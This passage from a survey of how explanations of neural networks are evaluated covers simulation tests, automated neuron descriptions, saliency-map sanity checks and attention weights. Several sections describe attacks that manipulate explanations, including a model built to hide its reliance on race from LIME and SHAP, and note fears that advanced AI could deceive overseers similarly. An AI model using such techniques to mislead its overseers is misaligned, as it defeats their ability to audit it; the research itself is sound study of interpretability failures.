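|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users, usually experts | The real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanation |
| Human-grounded | Often lay people | A simplified task | Participants predict what the model will answer |
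| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A formal proxy | A program counts the rules in the explanation |

The application-grounded test gives the strongest evidence because it measures how well the system serves its intended purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim added that researchers should use a demanding baseline and measure how much an explanation written by a person helps someone else do the task. Such tests are expensive, and Madsen and colleagues report that researchers working on language interpretability rarely run them.

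Human-grounded tests are cheaper. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested three:

- *Forced choice*: participants see two explanations and pick the better one.
- *Forward simulation*: participants see an input and an explanation, and predict the model's output.
- *Counterfactual simulation*: participants see an input, the output and an explanation, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

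Suppose a model decides on loans. In forward simulation, a participant predicts whether the model will lend to a particular applicant. In counterfactual simulation, the participant might say how much more a rejected applicant would have to earn to get the loan. In both cases the correct answer is what the model does, even when the model is wrong, so a participant who predicts a mistaken refusal has understood something about the model.

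Functionally-grounded tests need no participants, but Doshi-Velez and Kim thought they were most appropriate once somebody had validated the class of models on people. If a paper presents shorter rule lists as an improvement, for example, an earlier experiment should have shown that people understand shorter lists better. They made exceptions for methods that were still immature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

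They also wanted to learn which proxies work for which tasks, and imagined a large matrix for the purpose. Each row is a real task, each column is a method, and each entry records how well the method worked. One entry might say how much a decision tree of depth less than 4 helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. A standard technique, matrix factorisation, then looks for a short list of numbers $u_i$ for each task and $v_j$ for each method such that

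$$M_{ij} \approx u_i \cdot v_j$$

If a few hidden factors account for most of the results, researchers can predict which explanation method will suit a new task. Doshi-Velez and Kim guessed that the factors for tasks would include time pressure, the user's expertise, and whether the user wants to understand one decision or the whole model. For methods, they guessed that the number and kind of units in an explanation would matter.

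A table of twenty tasks and twenty methods has 400 entries, and each one needs an experiment in a real application. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged that this would be expensive and suggested testing their guesses on simplified tasks first.

Their most practical recommendation is that the evaluation should match the claim. If a paper claims that its explanations help doctors, it should test them on doctors, or at least on people doing very similar work. A paper that only claims to find sparser models can measure sparsity without running experiments on people. Under this rule, measuring sparsity isn't enough to support a claim that doctors will understand the model.

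### Readable models and apartment prices

Rudin proposed using simple models that people can read instead of opaque ones. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether such models help their users. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and registered their hypotheses before each one.

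Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five roughly equal groups. Four groups had a model with either two or eight features and a formula that was either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everybody saw the same apartments, and everybody with a model saw the same predictions for nearly all of them, so differences between the groups came from how the model was presented.

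The two-feature formula was

$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price.

In the forward simulation test, where people guess a model's predictions, those who could see the simple two-feature formula did best, by about 0.9 standard deviations. This and the other effect sizes for these experiments are calculated from the published test statistics and group sizes.

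The benefit didn't carry over to participants' decisions. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better by copying the model's predictions than by adjusting them. But those with the readable two-feature model followed it no more closely than those with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, and the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $50,000.

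The more worrying result came from an apartment the researchers invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula values it at about $1.5 million, of which $700,000 comes from the second and third bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula corrected this absurd price less than those who couldn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly $37,000. The gap was larger, about 0.34 standard deviations, when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices closer to the American median.

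The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw a model. Those who later saw the formula corrected the mistake about as well as the others. The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the strange layout, and that pricing the apartment first had made them look at it properly.

They tested this idea on another 800 people by showing half of them a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the price, as before, by about 0.37 standard deviations. With the warning, seeing the formula made no difference for the same apartment. For an even odder apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, a small gap remained, but it could easily have been chance. This fits the explanation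 that the formula overloaded people with information, though it doesn't rule out others.

The harm was fairly small, and the evidence for it comes from lay people using one kind of model for one task. Still, the result is a real problem for the assumption that a person who can see how a model works will catch its errors.

The researchers, however, could design the three-bathroom apartment because they had read the formula and noticed how much value it assigned to a bathroom. Transparency helped people who had time to look for failures but hindered those who had to judge one case after another. Safety researchers who inspect a model before its release are closer to the first group, while people who approve a model's actions all day are closer to the second.

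### Predicting what a model will answer

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, applied the two simulation tests to post hoc explanations and to a model with built-in ones. They noticed that participants in the original forward test could read the answer off LIME's explanation for an input, because it includes the model's predicted probability. Earlier studies had also left out a control group or baseline that saw the same examples without explanations.

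Their forward test therefore had four stages. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's answers, then predicted its answers on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the model's answers on the same new inputs again, so any improvement should come from the explanations. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input with the model's answer and predicted what the model would do with an edited version, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. This version is easier to score than Doshi-Velez and Kim's, in which participants invent the edit themselves.

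Hase and Bansal also balanced the examples so that the model was right half the time. Otherwise participants could have scored well by giving the true answer and ignoring the model.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They completed 39 usable tests and gave 2,166 answers. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other predicted from personal data whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. Besides LIME, the study covered four methods:

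- *Anchor* gives a rule that almost guarantees the model's answer, such as "the review contains this word".
- *Prototype* uses a different network, which works like the bird classifier from Rudin's collaborators and shows the learned example closest to the case.
- *Decision boundary* edits the input step by step until the answer changes.
- *Composite* combines LIME with the other three.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the explanations. The first two columns of results group the answers by type of data, and the last two group the same answers by type of test.

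| Method | Film reviews | Personal data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | **+11.25** | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | **+9.53** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |
| *Accuracy before explanations* | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |

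Only the two results in bold were statistically significant. LIME helped with personal data (p = 0.014), although the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 20 points. Prototype helped in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). Even these results deserve some caution, because the table contains 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result at this threshold. But the study was small, and most of the intervals are wide enough to include a useful improvement, so the failure to detect a benefit in most comparisons doesn't show that the explanations had none.

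In one failure, the model rated a review positive that called a film "bittersweet", and Anchor gave that word as the condition for the model's answer. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed several other words. Anchor's rule no longer applied, so it didn't help participants. LIME named five words but gave each a tiny weight, which made it look as though changing them wouldn't matter. The model's answer changed to negative, and only 7 of the 13 predictions participants made after seeing an explanation were right.

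Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the model had given its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings didn't predict whether they would get the edited example right. For film reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. For personal data, composite explanations were among the best rated but improved accuracy by only a third of a percentage point.

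This casts doubt on the forced-choice test, the easiest of the three that Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested. If people's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to what it lets them predict, asking them which explanation is better may measure only plausibility.

Researchers still use the simulation tests. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare two kinds of explanation for language models: input attributions put into words, and the reasons that models write for their own answers.

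### How rarely researchers test on people

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an XAI method at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked convincing. Fifty-eight percent included some quantitative evaluation, a share that had risen slightly. Only 22% included a user study, and that share stayed at about a fifth for years. Of those, 23% tested domain experts, so about 5% of all the papers reached Doshi-Velez and Kim's top level.

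A later count found a much lower rate of testing on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched a database of publications and found 18,254 papers on XAI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". The researchers checked those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the XAI papers, included tests of their explanations on people.

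That figure is probably too low. The search looked for "human" or "user" shortly before words such as "experiment", "test" or "interview", but not "study", so a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study" would count as having no human test. The total also includes any paper whose title or abstract used the right terms, while Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are imprecise, but point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. The 22% figure is the better estimate for new methods at leading conferences.

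Many of the tests that do exist are poor. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Some tests consisted of little more than the question "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Others compared the new method with an explanation that contained obvious mistakes.

Some researchers object on principle to testing explanations on people. Nauta and colleagues report the argument that users favour simple explanations close to what they already expect, so a user study can penalise a method that describes the network more accurately. This is a good argument against collecting users' opinions, but a weaker one against simulation tests, which check users' predictions against the model's actual behaviour. An explanation that only confirms what users expect should do badly on such a test.

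Evaluating explanations without people can also mislead. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Biessmann and Refiano which found that metrics computed without people didn't match human rankings of explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim had this risk in mind when they asked for proxies to be validated first.

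### Predicting what a unit responds to

Earlier studies of forward simulation had asked people to predict a model's final answer. Borowski and colleagues instead asked people to predict the activation of an intermediate part of an image classifier, and they credited the task to Doshi-Velez and Kim.

The explanation they tested was *feature visualisation*, a technique that Olah and colleagues had popularised and then used in their early work on circuits. A computer searches for an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible:

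$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

Here $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for image $x$. The penalty $R$ discourages noisy images, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Without such restrictions the results look like static, so people have to decide what a good picture looks like. The striking images in publications may therefore show what the designers found attractive rather than what the network detects.

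The study's units were feature maps in the image classifier Inception V1. Each feature map applies one learned detector across the whole image. Participants saw reference images that activated a feature map very strongly or very weakly, then had to choose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The references were either synthetic images from feature visualisation or ordinary photographs from the dataset.

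Ten participants chose correctly 82% (±4 points) of the time with synthetic references. Guessing would give 50%, and participants with no references did little better, so the synthetic images carry information about the unit. But with ordinary photographs, which the researchers included as a simple baseline, accuracy rose to 92% (±2 points). Participants were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner.

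A second experiment with 23 people gave the same result. Experts did no better than lay people. When participants saw a single reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. The first experiment also showed no significant difference between feature maps that looked especially interpretable and ones chosen at random.

The comparison may favour photographs, because participants had to judge photographs, and a reference of the same kind is easier to match. But a network in use also receives photographs, so this is a fair task for a method meant to explain what the network does. A more serious limit is that the two test images came from opposite extremes of activation, which the researchers chose to find out how well people could do at best. The result is therefore only weak evidence about images that activate a unit moderately, which could include features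 that neither kind of reference image shows.

A follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), asked people to predict the effect of an intervention. Participants saw an image that could be covered in one of two places and judged which cover would change the unit's activation more. They were right about 60% of the time without reference images and about two thirds of the time with them, and synthetic images again had no real advantage over photographs. This test is harder than matching similar pictures because participants have to know which part of the image matters.

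Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then applied the matching task to nine vision models in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Units in the newer and larger models were no easier to understand than those in Inception V1, which was almost ten years old.

### A language model in the person's place

Human tests can't cover every unit in a language model, which may have hundreds of thousands of neurons, or every feature in a sparse autoencoder, which may have millions. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI handed the task to another language model. Their automated interpretability score takes three steps:

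1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with a neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word) and writes a short description of what activates the neuron.
2. A language model that sees the description, but not the activations, predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some test passages.
3. A program compares the predictions $s_i$ with the real activations $a_i$, usually by their correlation:

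$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(a_i - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}}$$

A neuron might respond to the word "march" in any sense, so that its activations on the four tokens "they", "march", "every" and "March" are 0, 10, 0 and 10. Given the description "the month of March", the second model might predict 0, 0, 0 and 10, which gives a score of about 0.58. Given "the word *march*, as a verb or a month", it could predict all four activations correctly and score 1.

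The second step is forward simulation without a person. Later versions use an easier task, judging only whether a passage activates the feature, and count the correct answers.

The choice of passages matters as much here as it did for Borowski and colleagues. If most passages activate the neuron strongly, a description can score well while missing everything else the neuron responds to. A high score also shows only that the description predicts when a unit is active, not how the network uses that activity. Features from networks with random weights can score well too.

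In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, the automated score is a functionally-grounded proxy, so researchers should first check it on people. Bills and colleagues partly did this by showing human labellers the passages and activations and asking them to rank several descriptions of the same neuron. The labellers tended to prefer descriptions with higher scores, and agreed with the score more often when the gap between scores was large.

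This is useful evidence that the score isn't arbitrary, but it tests preference, and the preferences of Hase and Bansal's participants were a poor guide to what they could predict. A stronger check would be to give people and the language model the same descriptions and passages, then see whether the same descriptions help both. They might not, because a language model could make good use of a description full of obscure programming terms that most readers wouldn't understand.

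How much this matters depends on who will use the descriptions, because the evaluation should match the claim. If a program uses them to search a model for suspicious features, a language model is the user, so testing them on one is reasonable. If a human auditor reads the label "deception" on a feature and has to decide what the model will do, the evidence should come from people making that kind of prediction.

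## Tests of saliency maps and attention weights (2017–2021)

Nobody knows what the correct saliency map for a deep network looks like, so researchers can't check a map against it. Tests on people avoid this problem by measuring what an explanation helps someone do. From 2017, several groups instead altered the input or the network in a way they understood, then checked whether the explanation changed when it should have and otherwise stayed the same.

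### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built pairs of networks that produce the same outputs from differently encoded versions of the same images. Each neuron in a network's first layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs and adds a constant, its bias, so changing the bias can exactly cancel the effect of adding a fixed amount to the inputs.

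A neuron with weight 2, bias 0 and input 1 has an output of 2. Adding 3 to the input, which makes it 4, and changing the bias to −6 leaves the output at $2 \times 4 - 6 = 2$ and the gradient at 2. But the explanation given by gradient times input quadruples, from $2 \times 1 = 2$ to $2 \times 4 = 8$, even though the neuron does the same job with the same information.

Kindermans and colleagues thought an explanation should stay the same after such a change, a requirement they called *input invariance*. They tested it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons and an accuracy of 98.3%. For one version of the network, black was encoded as 0 and white as 1. For the other, black was −1 and white was 0. The two versions produced identical gradient maps and identical maps from *guided backpropagation*, a popular variant of the gradient that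 gives much cleaner pictures. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero produced different maps for the two versions.

A good defense of integrated gradients is that a baseline of zero means a black image in the first encoding and a white one in the second, so the two maps compare the digit with different images. In the one-neuron example, moving the baseline from 0 to 3 along with the input gives $(4 - 3) \times 2 = 2$ again. Kindermans and colleagues found the same on MNIST, where integrated gradients gave identical maps for both networks when they used the darkest pixel value as the baseline.

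But they could defeat that baseline as well, by adding a checkerboard to the images instead of a uniform amount. They then drew a cat by hand and worked out which shift would make gradient times input display it. To get the map $\hat{s}$ from the digit $x$, they chose

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial f / \partial x} - x$$

because the gradient times $(x + m)$ is then exactly $\hat{s}$. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The predictions didn't change, but gradient times input and integrated gradients now showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. The one attribution method that resisted was PatternAttribution, which Kindermans had helped to invent and which adapts its reference point to the data.

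Integrated gradients would not have shown the cat if the baseline had been shifted by the same cat, and Kindermans and colleagues accepted that normalising the data could undo the shifts they had tried. They were worried about users who don't know that a shift has happened. Anyone would notice a cat on top of a digit, but a misplaced pattern in an audio recording is much harder to spot. The experiment shows that a reader can't interpret the map without knowing the baseline, not that integrated gradients is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which proposes a checklist for reporting attributions, likewise traces many of their failures to choices that researchers leave unstated, including the baseline.

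### Changing the map but not the answer

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, left the network alone and made tiny changes to the image. They searched for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

and leaves the predicted class as it was. Here $I$ is the saliency map, $D$ measures how much the map has changed, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change. Depending on $D$, the attack can dim the brightest pixels in the map, move the map's centre, or concentrate the map on a region the attacker picks. In one case, a network correctly classified a photograph of a trailer truck, and the attack moved the map's focus to a cloud above the truck. The photograph looked the same and the network still gave the right answer.

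The researchers attacked gradient maps, integrated gradients and a third method, *DeepLIFT*, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. The 512 test photographs came from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and a network called SqueezeNet had classified all of them correctly. The attacks worked on all three methods, though integrated gradients was the hardest to manipulate. Even random noise of 8 units per pixel, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, left less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. This measure overstates the change because it counts exact pixels, and the overall shape of the maps didn't change much under random noise.

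Ghorbani and colleagues traced the fragility partly to the number of inputs. Suppose the model's score is $g(w \cdot x)$, a weighted sum passed through a curve. If an attacker nudges every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight, the gradient changes, relative to its size, by

$$\epsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_1\,\frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ adds up the sizes of the weights. With $d$ equal weights whose squares add up to 1, that sum is $\sqrt{d}$. It is 2 for a model with four inputs and about 388 for a colour image 224 pixels square, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect. A linear model is immune because its gradient is the same everywhere.

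They noted that these attacks don't break the explanation methods. A gradient map shows the effect of small changes to one particular image, and the altered image has a different gradient, so the fragility is in the network. This may still be a problem for a doctor who chooses a biopsy site by looking at the bright part of the map, since a nearly identical scan with the same diagnosis could have led to a different site.

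In 2019 Dombrowski and colleagues also showed that people can manipulate explanations by making nearly imperceptible changes to the input. Their work suggests a partial defence. According to the summary in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021), the problem is closely connected to the sharp corner in functions such as ReLU, and using smoother functions makes the explanations more robust.

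An attacker who builds the model can also design it to mislead explanation methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues, including LIME co-inventor Singh, exploited the fact that both methods run the model on artificially altered inputs. Many of these inputs look unlike any real case, so a second classifier can learn to recognise them. Their model predicted reoffending from race when given a real person's record, and from an irrelevant feature when given an altered one. LIME and SHAP mostly sampled the harmless behaviour, so their explanations could hide the model's reliance on race. Safety researchers fear that advanced AI could deceive people in this way without anyone designing it to.

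### Randomising the network

The shift test checks whether an explanation stays the same when the network's behaviour does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues instead tested whether the map changed when they destroyed what a network had learned. Been Kim, who had written the 2017 evaluation proposal with Doshi-Velez, worked on both papers.

They started from the worrying observation that some saliency maps look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that highlights sharp transitions in a picture. An edge detector involves no trained model, so it can't explain one. But because objects have edges, it often highlights what a person would expect the network to use.

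In *cascading randomisation*, researchers replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and recompute the map. They then randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 steps to Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. They also tested two smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a set of pictures of clothes. Separately, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others alone.

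In their other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, because it has learned nothing general about what a 0 or a shoe looks like. If its maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't be showing how images relate to their labels. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random and getting the same explanations as before.

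To compare maps, they used four measures:

- the rank correlation between the pixels' scores, which is high if both maps order the pixels in the same way;
- the same correlation after removing the plus and minus signs;
- *SSIM*, a measure of how similar two images are in structure, which compares them patch by patch;
- the correlation between the directions of the edges in the two maps.

Gradient maps changed when the weights did, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, whatever the network and dataset. The same was true of guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's. The researchers also tried guided backpropagation on a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray. The maps for the trained network and for one with completely random weights were virtually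 indistinguishable.

| Method | Same map after the MNIST shift? | Different map after randomising the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | Yes | No |
| Gradient times input | No | Signs change, outline remains |
| Integrated gradients | Depends on the baseline | Signs change, outline remains |
| Grad-CAM | Not tested | Yes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Not tested | No |

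A good method should have "yes" in both columns. Guided backpropagation shows why one test isn't enough, since a method unaffected by most of what the network has learned can easily be unaffected by a shift too.

The mixed results come from multiplying by the input. Suppose an image has four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and two networks with random weights have the gradients $(0.9, -0.3, 0.7, -0.4)$ and $(-0.2, 0.8, -0.6, 0.5)$. Gradient times input gives $(0, 0, 0.7, -0.4)$ for the first network and $(0, 0, -0.6, 0.5)$ for the second. The last two pixels have opposite signs in the two maps, so each counts for the answer in one map and against it in the other. But if the display shows only the sizes of the scores, both maps highlight those two pixels, because the other two are black and always score zero.

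Adebayo and colleagues got the same result with a photograph of a bird. They could still see the bird in the integrated gradients map after randomising several blocks of the network, although the signed rank correlation had dropped to zero almost immediately. They concluded that visual inspection is a poor way to judge a map. The 2023 review *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* also notes that the numerical measures and the visual impression disagreed for some methods.

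### Why the cleanest maps failed

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had already worked out what guided backpropagation does. To compute an ordinary gradient, a program works backwards from the output and stops at every neuron that was inactive. Guided backpropagation also discards negative gradients at each ReLU:

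$$R_{\text{below}} = \mathbf{1}[\text{activation} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R_{\text{above}} > 0]\;R_{\text{above}}$$

Nie and colleagues proved that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters. A filter is a small set of weights that the network slides across the image, and it is active wherever it matches the patch beneath it. Suppose a patch is $(1, 0)$ and the filters are random points scattered evenly around zero. The active filters have a positive first number, and their average is about $(0.8, 0)$, in the same direction as the patch. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters using only positive multipliers, so it redraws each patch and so the whole image. An ordinary gradient uses both positive and negative multipliers, which cancel out in a random network and leave noise.

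The small size of the filters matters because reproducing a small patch takes fewer of them. In experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters produced a clearer image than a random fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons.

In a trained network, the early layers react mainly to edges and ignore plain areas, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. This explains why its maps resemble the output of an edge detector. Nie and colleagues checked this on VGG-16, another image classifier. They changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same and still showed a panda.

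Several other methods fail for a different reason. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied techniques that pass a "relevance" score back through the network by special rules. In many of them, each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices pushes every starting point towards the same direction. Take a network that uses this matrix at every layer:

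$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose $(1, 0)$ stands for a request to explain "cat" and $(0, 1)$ for a request to explain "dog". After one layer these become $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, which are still easy to tell apart. After three layers they are $(13, 8)$ and $(8, 5)$, where the first number is 1.625 and 1.6 times the second, respectively. Since programs rescale a map before displaying it, the two explanations will look almost identical. Randomising the last layers changes only the starting point, so it barely affects the map either.

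Sixt and colleagues saw this on VGG-16, where one version of *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". Other researchers had used that version to look for evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. PatternAttribution, which had passed the shift test, also failed. Of the modified methods Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT passed, because it allows positive and negative scores to mix. When they removed the mixing, DeepLIFT failed too.

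These proofs make the failures much more convincing than the pictures alone. They also help explain how a map for "Siberian husky" can look like a map for "transverse flute", as in Rudin's example. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) reads such maps more charitably, as representing the input information that the network used rather than scoring the inputs. Even on that reading, a user who treats brightness as importance will be mistaken.

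### Objections to the randomisation test

Some objections concern how the researchers processed the maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that Sundararajan and Taly replied that integrated gradients passes the cascading test if the scores keep their signs. Adebayo and colleagues' own signed correlations support this objection, but it doesn't help a user who sees a map without signs.

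Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured how much of the problem comes from multiplying by the input. They computed integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without the factor $(x - x')$. Without it, the maps looked random once the cascade had reached the third layer, and their SSIM with the original maps was about half as high. They then repeated the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. With or without the factor, the scores changed as soon as the first layer was randomized. To get one score per word, a user adds up the scores for all the numbers that represent the word, so the positive and negative scores largely cancel out. They averaged over only ten examples, but that is enough to show that a method that fails on images needn't fail on text.

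Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that when a trained network and a random one produce similar saliency maps, the similarity could come from the task rather than the explanation method. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should rely on the digit and a random network will also respond to it. Maps that highlight the digit may therefore be correct for both networks.

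They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of its input. One task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the correct label. They trained a network to about 77% accuracy on these pairs and compared its saliency maps with those of a random network. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient.

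This finding may be compatible with that of Nie and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. Nie and colleagues found that the trained convolutional layers determine which patches remain in a guided backpropagation map. Training on the pairs could have taught those layers to filter out baboons. If so, guided backpropagation depends on part of what the network has learned, and calling it independent of the model is too strong. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence also consists largely of example maps, the kind of evidence Adebayo and colleagues had warned about.

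The objection doesn't make the method useful to most users, either. If the maps for a trained and an untrained network are the same because both are correct, a developer still can't tell from the map whether the network learned the right thing. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they argue that, given a suitable task, so many methods can meet this requirement that the test can't show which is best.

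Binder and colleagues attacked the scoring. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the two maps in a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the whole score is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Adebayo and colleagues had published figures that illustrate this. As a calibration, they measured the SSIM between pairs of purely random maps and got values below 0.001. A program that ignored the network and printed static would therefore pass with top marks. Gradient maps are notoriously noisy, and this may account for some of their success.

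Binder and colleagues also argued that a good map *shouldn't* change completely under cascading randomisation. The randomisation begins at the output, so in its early steps the lower layers still work. If they don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layers above them can use it, and the lake should stay dark in the map. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of activations is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, then by their formula, when the strong group pushes a randomised neuron up, the weak group has only about a 3% chance of pushing it up further. Some networks also have connections that skip layers, so randomising one layer leaves much of the output unchanged.

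They also found that guided backpropagation and LRP beat the gradient on a test that covers the highlighted regions and measures the drop in the network's output. Several of them had invented LRP, so they had a stake in the result, and such deletion tests have faults too. But the argument about noise doesn't depend on which method scores best. They recommended the randomisation test only as a yes-or-no check on whether the network's weights affect the map, not for ranking methods that pass.

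A pass is therefore weak evidence. It rules out a map that acts like an edge detector, but not one that is random noise, and it doesn't establish that the bright regions caused the answer. Researchers sometimes forget this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies the cascading test to a new image classifier, finds low similarity, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". A failure is more informative, especially when its cause can be proved, as Nie and colleagues did. It means the map would have looked much the same if the relevant layers had learned nothing. The same comparison with a random network later proved useful for probes and sparse autoencoders.

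### Whether attention weights explain an answer

To researchers who worked on language, attention weights looked like a simpler explanation. Many of their networks computed one weight for each word, as an attention head does. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they are easy to display as a heat map over the text. They also come from inside the model, which can make them seem faithful.

In 2019 Jain and Wallace challenged the use of attention weights as explanations in *Attention is not Explanation*. Most of their experiments used recurrent networks that process a text in both directions before an attention layer combines the results. The tasks included answering questions and classifying film reviews, news articles and medical records. Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. If all three measured importance,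 they should have ranked the words similarly, but the correlations were generally weak.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of a trained network and nothing else. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the answer. For each text, they also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but gave almost the same answer. One negative film review contained the phrase "what a waste of time", and most of the network's attention was on "waste". They found alternative weights that shifted the attention to words such as "myself" and "was", and the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. They argued that if such different heat maps go with the same answer, it is misleading to present one of them as the reason for it.

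Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. (Wiegreffe later co-wrote *Mechanistic?*, the paper on the meanings of "mechanistic".) Their first main objection was that an answer can have more than one explanation, so finding a second heat map doesn't refute the first. Their second was that a network learns its attention weights together with its other weights, but Jain and Wallace inserted their alternatives by hand, separately for each text, and no trained network had produced them.

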